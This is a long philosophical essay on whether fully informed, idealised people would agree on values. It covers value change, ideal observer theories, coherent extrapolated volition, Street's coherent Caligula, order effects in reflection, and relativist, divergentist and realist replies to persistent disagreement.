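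A society can therefore abolish slavery even though few of its members have acquired a new terminal value. The enslaved had always wanted freedom, many petitioners may have applied an existing dislike of cruelty to facts they had just learned, and some politicians were motivated by votes. Newton is more likely to have changed his terminal values, but he described his past as an error: "What I did, I did ignorantly."

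### Discovery, malfunction or change

Newton's remark shows how a defender of the shared core can accommodate almost any example. If a person's new values seem better, the defender can say that the person discovered what they had valued all along, since people can be wrong about their own ends. If the new values seem worse, the defender can say that something went wrong with the person, which leaves no case that would count as a real change of ends.

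Ordinary intuitions about whether someone's values have changed are unreliable, because people seem to sort changes by whether they like them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people regard a change in someone's morality or personality as more drastic than other changes, and an unwelcome change as more drastic than a welcome one. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in 2014 that people were more likely to say that someone's "true self" had emerged when the person had changed for the better. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about which change was better, each group tended to see the true self in the change it approved of.

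The person's own judgment afterwards isn't a reliable guide either. The student who now loves music is glad that she changed, but so is the recruit who no longer minds beating people. People are likely to approve of any lasting change in their own values. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to choose, before seeing the result, signs of discovery and malfunction that don't depend on which values the person ends up with.

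One sign of discovery is that the person's earlier choices already pointed towards the new value. Suppose a researcher asks childless people what they would give up for a child, and most of them accurately predict what they do give up five years later. Parenthood would then have revealed or triggered values they already had. Discovery should also depend on what people learn, not how they learn it. If Sally changed her mind because pregnancy taught her something about the fetus, other women who learn the same thing from a midwife or a film should tend to change their minds too. If only pregnancy has this effect, and women who have been pregnant can't name anything they learned from it that bears on the question, discovery becomes a less plausible explanation.

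Malfunction should show up in tasks that have right answers and don't involve the disputed value, such as remembering a story, predicting the result of a choice or carrying out one's own plan. Prefrontal patients do badly on some of these tasks, which is independent evidence that their judgement is impaired, but it doesn't follow that their moral verdict is mistaken. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, an area needed for memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save several *less* often than healthy people did, and they had stronger emotional reactions to the dilemmas. If brain damage discredited a verdict, it would discredit both approval and disapproval of the sacrifice.

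Some utilitarians would say that the healthy majority are the ones misled by their emotions. *Cold or calculating?* explains that these utilitarians think they reach their unpopular conclusions by examining a gut reaction that other people simply follow. The volunteers on citalopram present the same difficulty in reverse, since they condemned killing in more cases than usual. An impairment is a reason to distrust whatever depends on the impaired ability, but someone still has to show that the moral verdict depended on it.

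If a person adopts a new value when their relevant beliefs were accurate before and after, their abilities are intact, and nothing in their earlier choices pointed to it, the remaining explanation is a real change of ends. The evidence for such a change is much stronger if chance determined its cause. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker used the American draft lottery of 1969, which assigned numbers by date of birth. Men with low numbers were the most likely to be sent to Vietnam. They became more opposed to the war and more liberal than men with high numbers, and some of the difference lasted for decades. Since the numbers were random, the two groups should have started out with the same values on average. Both groups can't have been discovering what they had valued all along, unless they had valued different things or one group hadn't fully discovered its values.

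Men who expected to go to Vietnam had a reason to read about it, so some of them may have changed their beliefs about the war before their values changed. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask both these men and those who did not expect to go what they knew about the war, and compare only men who knew the same things. Even then, a lasting difference might come from self-interest at the time of the draft that later became a habit, and a defender of a universal core would want to correct that too.

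By these standards, the shock experiment comes closest to showing that the weight people give a value can change without a change in belief. The drug was assigned at random, and the people who took it received no new information. But the effect presumably wore off with the drug, and it changed how much weight people gave to pain, which they already cared about. The experiment therefore lends more support to the view that people give different weights to shared values than to the view that their ends have nothing in common.

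The clearest case of a change in the ends themselves is a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit a large estate. He expects that wealth will make him lose his ideals, and he tells his wife that if this happens she should regard him as having ceased to exist. Suppose he is right, and the middle-aged landowner thinks the young man was a fool. The landowner can't say that he merely discovered what his younger self had wanted, because the young man had predicted exactly what the landowner would value and had rejected it. The landowner may also keep excellent accounts and have a perfect memory, so there is no independent sign of malfunction. The defender can then only say that owning the estate has biased him. That may be true, but having no estate to lose may also have biased the young man.

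## Whether fully corrected people would agree

The young Russian and the landowner he becomes might agree if neither were biased. A defender of the shared core who says so is making a claim about hypothetical people who know every relevant fact, reason without error, and have no interest or habit that distorts their judgement. Philosophers have described such people in several ways, and each description leaves something out.

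### Five ways to idealise a judge

The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the classic description of a fully corrected person in 1952. His *ideal observer* knows every nonmoral fact and can imagine all of them as vividly as if he were there. He has no interests or emotions directed at particular people, and he is consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth defined a right act as one that any such observer would approve of.

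Firth's ideal observer has no father, so a Confucian might doubt that the observer is qualified to judge a son who reports his father for stealing a sheep. The requirement that the observer be "otherwise normal" is a bigger problem, because people who are normal in one society may react to a dying bird differently from people who are normal in another. If two observers met all of Firth's conditions and one approved of an act while the other condemned it, the act would be neither right nor wrong by his definition.

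Brandt later proposed a test that anyone could at least begin to carry out. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person thinks about the relevant facts repeatedly and as vividly as possible, while nobody praises or scolds them. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him when he was three might lose the fear after picturing hundreds of harmless ones, and Brandt would then call the fear irrational. But he accepted that a desire acquired early enough might never fade, and his test would count it as rational, even if it was a desire to hurt people.

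David Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented vividly in more than one way. A film of the Hopi child's delight and a film of the bird's last minutes could both be accurate, but Brandt's test includes no rule for deciding how long each should run.

Michael Smith made agreement part of what it means to have a reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have a reason to do whatever fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent, unified set of desires. Smith thought that when people talk about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, then on his view there would be no such reasons.

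Smith was hopeful that fully corrected people would agree, partly because argument had already produced wide agreement about slavery. But coherence doesn't determine which of two conflicting attitudes a person should give up. Two of the students who condemned Julie and Mark became more consistent in opposite ways, one by withdrawing her verdict and the other by abandoning her principle.

In 2004, Yudkowsky used idealisation to work out what goal people should give a very powerful AI when their own values might be badly mistaken. He proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act on these wishes only where they cohered, so the proposal did not require people to agree about everything.

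Growing up together would probably make people more alike even if it taught them nothing. Children raised in the same village tend to share an accent, but nobody takes this as evidence that the accent is correct. If people agreed under Yudkowsky's conditions, it would be hard to tell how much of the agreement came from correcting errors and how much from growing up together.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He admitted that if this prediction was false, it would be hard to believe that people can recognise moral truths by thinking about them. Part of his evidence was that three rival traditions in moral philosophy seemed to him to lead to the same principles once he had improved each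 one.

The strength of Parfit's prediction that people would agree depends on what counts as a "distorting influence". If anything that leads people away from the moral truth counts, then anyone who still disagreed with that truth would by definition have distorted judgement, and the prediction would be safe but nearly empty. If only things like self-interest, fatigue and fear count, the prediction is a substantive claim that could be false.

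### Coherent eccentrics

In 1984 Parfit imagined a man who seems to know everything relevant and still wants something absurd. The man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or agony. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less.

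Sharon Street disagreed in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". She argued that people find the man irrational partly because they haven't imagined him in enough detail. The details do matter. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having arranged an agonising operation for that day. His earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones arranging for the Tuesday self to suffer. That man is far from coherent, but a version without the conflict would be much less like anyone we know.

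Another of Street's eccentrics is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torment other people. He knows exactly what his victims feel and how he came to enjoy hurting them. None of his other aims conflicts with his cruelty, and he would approve of it after any amount of reflection. Street thinks he is making no mistake, because a person's reasons come from that person's own values. On her view, Caligula has good reason to torture people, though everyone else has good reason to stop him.

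Followers of Kant think that Caligula must be inconsistent. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that people who treat their aims as worth pursuing because they have chosen them must value their own capacity to choose, and that consistency then requires them to value the same capacity in others. If this argument worked, it would be a powerful correction, because it would show that cruelty is a kind of mistake in reasoning. But Caligula may simply value torment, without believing that his choosing it makes it valuable. Even if he values his own capacity to choose, he can value it because it is his, as a mother values her own child more than the equally helpless baby next door.

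Street grants that perfectly coherent cruel people may not exist. The cruel people we know of also want love or admiration, fear pain, and resent being treated as they treat others, so full reflection might well set some of their values against their cruelty. She thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula would resemble a visitor from another planet more than a Roman emperor.

One possible Caligula is enough to refute Smith's claim, which is about every fully rational agent, but not the idea of a shared core, which allows for exceptions. Yudkowsky expects humans to agree far more than minds in general would. In one of his stories, as Carlsmith recounts it, humans meet an insect-like species that eats its own suffering children. The aliens keep the practice on reflection, even after they become able to change it, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children".

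### Learning the same things in a different order

Ordinary people might also end up with different values if they met the same facts and arguments in a different order. Suppose Carl, who gave each of the 50 displaced families a weight of 0.3, sees a film about a flooded village that raises that weight by 0.2, whatever it was before. A friend then points out that he has never objected to motorways that displace families, and Carl, embarrassed, halves the weight.

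If Carl sees the film first, he ends with (0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.25. If he talks to his friend first, he ends with 0.3 ÷ 2 + 0.2 = 0.35. Now consider a dam that would save 15 lives:

film first: 15 − 50 × 0.25 = +2.5, so he supports the dam

friend first: 15 − 50 × 0.35 = −2.5, so he opposes it

In both cases he has learned the same things and believes nothing false.

Brandt's repeated exposure helps a little. If Carl alternates between the film and the friend for long enough, his starting weight of 0.3 stops mattering, and his weight settles into a cycle of about 0.4 after each viewing and 0.2 after each conversation. Two people who started far apart would end up in the same cycle, which is a kind of agreement. But Carl would oppose the dam after every film and support it after every conversation, and he would still have to decide which state of mind to trust.

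Repetition can't help when one experience prevents another. A young man who joins a monastery at 18 may never be able to feel what attracts other people to ambition, and a man who has spent thirty years in business may never feel the appeal of monastic life. David Sobel raised a related problem for theories that appeal to full information. Living some lives involves not knowing about the alternatives, so nobody could experience every option from the inside while keeping the others in mind to compare them.

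A defender can answer that the order in which people consider things affects only imperfect people. A juror who convicts because the prosecutor spoke last has made a mistake, and an ideal Carl would consider the film and the motorways together and give each the correct weight. A moral realist can say this, because realists think there is a correct weight for Carl to find. But someone who thinks Carl's ideal judgement makes a weight correct can't use the correct weight to decide how his ideal self should think.

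### Choosing an ideal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to favour the view that people ought to value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value, but he now doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether her idealised self is an egoist may therefore depend on whether it has read the novel. She now thinks of the novel as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. More facts won't settle the matter, because she already knows what the book would do to her.

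She could look for a procedure that is correct regardless of what anyone prefers. Carlsmith finds full information the most promising candidate, but it leaves much undecided. Facts about the world don't establish how much to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple principle, or whether people judge better in a calm mood than a passionate one.

If she instead uses the procedure she already favours, she lets her opinions about how to reflect control all her other values. Suppose a man enjoys seeing a colleague fail and wishes he didn't. Most people would say his ideal self has lost the enjoyment and kept the wish. But both are desires, and favouring the wish needs a justification. The method also makes him infallible about how to reflect. If he would rather stop thinking before he reaches an awkward conclusion, his ideal self stops there too.

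Her last option is to use the procedure that her ideal self would choose. This is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that would win under the best voting system. It also rules out few procedures, because people who have been successfully brainwashed will usually approve of the brainwashing.

Choosing an idealisation requires prior values, so people with different values may choose differently. A Confucian could require a good judge to have spent a lifetime caring for parents, while Firth would remove any special feeling the judge had for them. Each could confidently predict that properly idealised people would agree with him.

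Carlsmith still sees some use in reflection. He expects almost none of the plausible idealised versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, whatever else they disagreed about. A defender of the shared core can build on this by including only values that survive under every reasonable idealisation. Someone still has to decide which idealisations are reasonable, but if a value survives under Firth's conditions, Brandt's and the Confucian's, it matters less which of them is right. This core would probably be small and might consist mostly of things to avoid.

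### Whether further reflection would bring people together

People with different moral outlooks already agree on a good deal, and some of the remaining disagreement comes from false beliefs. But Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill do not think reflection would resolve all of the remaining disagreement. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, they ask whether most people would come to agree closely enough about what a very good future contains to aim at the same one.

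They accept that people almost everywhere value health, wealth and freedom, but point out that these are useful for nearly any purpose. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure is good in itself, and another thinks only satisfied desires are. Both will support a cure for malaria. But if technology let them create whatever lives they thought best, the first might choose uniform bliss in which nobody wants much, and the second might think such a life hardly worth having.

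People also have reasons to conform. In 1890 the president of the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Pressure on what people say can eventually change what they believe, so some present agreement may not reflect what people would conclude on their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other. If they walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, which may be why people's views are still close.

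The comparison is persuasive only if nothing draws the walkers back towards each other. Suppose two people start out giving some value the same weight, and each year of reflection randomly moves the weight each gives it up or down by one step. After n years the typical gap between them is √(2n) steps, which is about 14 after a century and 141 after 10,000 years. If each person's weighting also moves a tenth of the way back towards some common point each year, the typical gap levels off at about 3 steps.

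The moral truth could supply this pull if realists are right, and shared feelings such as pity might supply it if values come from human psychology. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either would be enough. If there is a moral truth, people may find it so strange that they refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there isn't, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little to guide people towards the same answers on what they call the "free parameters" of ethics. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain should have them.

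They are also unimpressed by past moral progress. People judge history by modern values, so it naturally seems to them to have moved in the right direction. Besides, many reforms happened because the victims protested, organised and went on strike, which neither chickens nor people who don't yet exist can do.

Better advice might not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let people reflect far more than they can now, but many people may not want the results. In their example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that after countless years of reflection they could not justify favouring one person over all the others who need the money, but most people would still buy the present.

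These arguments make exact agreement unlikely, but a shared core requires much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that people with different ultimate values could agree on which improvements to make first, such as ending easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty, and disagree only about later ones. People may value some of these improvements only as means to other ends. But they may still share a strong aversion to agony, even if no particular kind of bliss attracts them all.

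Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, go further in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They think much AI safety work assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal as an example. They compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with a different one and still have a consistent geometry.

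Leibo and colleagues choose to treat disagreement as permanent. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?" They think courts, customs and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people's values differ. They therefore want different communities to be able to shape the rules for the AI systems they use, within wider limits.

This may be sensible policy whether or not the axiom is true, since people have to live together long before anyone is fully corrected. It is less well supported as a claim about whether fully corrected people would agree. Leibo and colleagues say that some disagreements seem to persist despite more education, information and time to think, but the people they describe are still far from ideal. They also accept that better information and discussion might resolve some disagreements. Yudkowsky's proposal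 doesn't depend on their axiom in full, because it allows for wishes that don't cohere.

Correcting people's beliefs raises a deeper difficulty, because people differ over what counts as a good reason to believe something. Some trust repeated experiments, while others trust a sacred text or the wisdom of elders. Calling someone fully informed therefore assumes a view about what counts as evidence. This matters for questions such as whether human beings have souls, which Christians traditionally affirm and Buddhists deny. It matters less for whether a bird feels pain, which the Hopi and their critics agreed about.

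### What actual disagreement can show

In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis treats the extent and persistence of moral disagreement as evidence that some of it would survive under ideal conditions. He suggests two likely examples: whether the death penalty is immoral even if it deters crime, and whether it is wrong to eat animals that die instantly and painlessly.

Paul Bloomfield and Smyth have both pointed out that people's current disagreements are weak evidence of what fully corrected people would disagree about. Actual people are ignorant, biased and short of time, so we would expect them to disagree whether or not fully corrected people would. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disagreement we see had a probability of 0.99 if fully corrected people would disagree and 0.95 if they would agree. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then raise their confidence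 that fully corrected people would disagree from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%.

Present agreement has the same limit, so widespread approval of loyalty and courage can't establish what people would approve of after correction. Better evidence would show what happens to a disagreement as people come closer to being fully corrected. Ethicists are a rough test, since they have more time than most people to study the facts and look for their own biases. Sampson observes in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that they seem no closer to consensus than philosophers were in Socrates' day.

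Sampson also notes that hardly any moral philosopher denies that pain is bad, thinks that hair colour alone is a reason to harm someone, or believes that a crying baby deserves punishment for waking its parents. This agreement is modest evidence for a core, though philosophers share much besides careful reasoning, including a similar education.

The record of moral disagreement could also reflect how little time people have had to work on ethics. Parfit wrote in 1984 that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether everyone would come to agree, as they do in mathematics. That is a reason not to despair, though it isn't evidence that agreement will come.

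### If ideal people would still disagree

If fully corrected people would differ, one response is metaethical relativism, which Street adopts, as Harman did. *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* (Dogramaci 2021) explains their version as adding a missing term to moral claims. On this view, the truth of a claim such as "the victim's pain is a reason for Caligula to stop" depends on a moral framework, although people ordinarily think the claim is complete without one. For Street, the framework is Caligula's own evaluative attitudes, which make the claim false. The same claim about Ann is true, given her attitudes.

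Dogramaci rejects this conclusion. He thinks Harman and Street reach it because they want to interpret people's moral judgements as mostly true, but there is another way to do that. Caligula's word "wrong" might express a different concept from ours, one that correctly applies to the things he uses it for. Torture would then be simply wrong, and Caligula would not be denying it, because he would be talking about something else. The child-eating aliens are easy to understand in this way, since their "good" seems to mean something different from ours.

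If Dogramaci is right, radical differences in values imply less than relativists suppose, but the differences remain. Caligula still wants to torture his victims, who still want him to stop. The reply is also less convincing when applied to people like Ann and Carl, who learned their moral words in the same language and argue about the same dam.

Davis defends a second response, which he calls *divergentism*. According to divergentism, moral claims are true or false, and their truth isn't relative to anyone's standards, but people could disagree forever even if they had all the information and reasoned well. At least one of them would be mistaken, but only in a special sense. Davis can say this because he has in mind theories on which moral truth depends partly on the rules people follow when they make moral claims, and those rules refer to human responses and practices. Ideal people could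 follow the rules faithfully and still reach different conclusions.

Davis argues that relativists need this idea too. Suppose Ann and Carl accept the same framework, including the principle that a dam's benefits must justify its harms. They can still disagree about what the principle implies for a particular valley. A relativist could say that each is right relative to some second framework for interpreting the first, but Ann and Carl might also disagree about what the second one implies, and so on without end. At some point the relativist has to admit that two people can disagree within one framework without either having reasoned badly. Davis then asks why we shouldn't explain all such disagreement this way and do without frameworks.

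It is hard to say what the special kind of mistake is. If Carl has every relevant fact, has reasoned perfectly and followed all the rules, he could do nothing to discover it. Crispin Wright, who defended a similar view at length, later abandoned it.

Realists can accept the consequence that Davis tries to soften. On a realist view like Russ Shafer-Landau's, ideal people don't have to agree, and Caligula is mistaken about what he has reason to do no matter how coherent and well informed he is.

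Disagreement among ideal people again threatens moral knowledge, and more seriously here because realists can't blame it on ignorance, bias or self-interest. Dogramaci describes the sceptic's argument as a kind of lottery. If 20 people hold 20 incompatible moral views and none has any special evidence, each has at best a 1 in 20 chance of being right. A realist who believes that Caligula is wrong has to explain why her own view isn't just as likely to be wrong as the others.

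Sampson replies that arguments of this kind undermine themselves. One relies on the principle that people should lose confidence in a belief when equally capable people reject it. But equally capable philosophers reject that principle, so by its own standard nobody should be confident in it. He finds the same problem in other arguments from disagreement, because their premises are as controversial as the moral beliefs they target. His reply may entitle a realist to keep believing that Caligula is wrong, but it gives her no way to convince him and no reason to expect that more reflection would.

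Ideal people might also disagree about only part of morality. Perhaps they would all condemn torturing a pig for fun but disagree about eating one that had died painlessly. A person could then be a realist about the torture and a relativist about eating the dead pig. Under Firth's definition, the torture would be wrong because every ideal observer would condemn it, but eating the dead pig would be neither right nor wrong.
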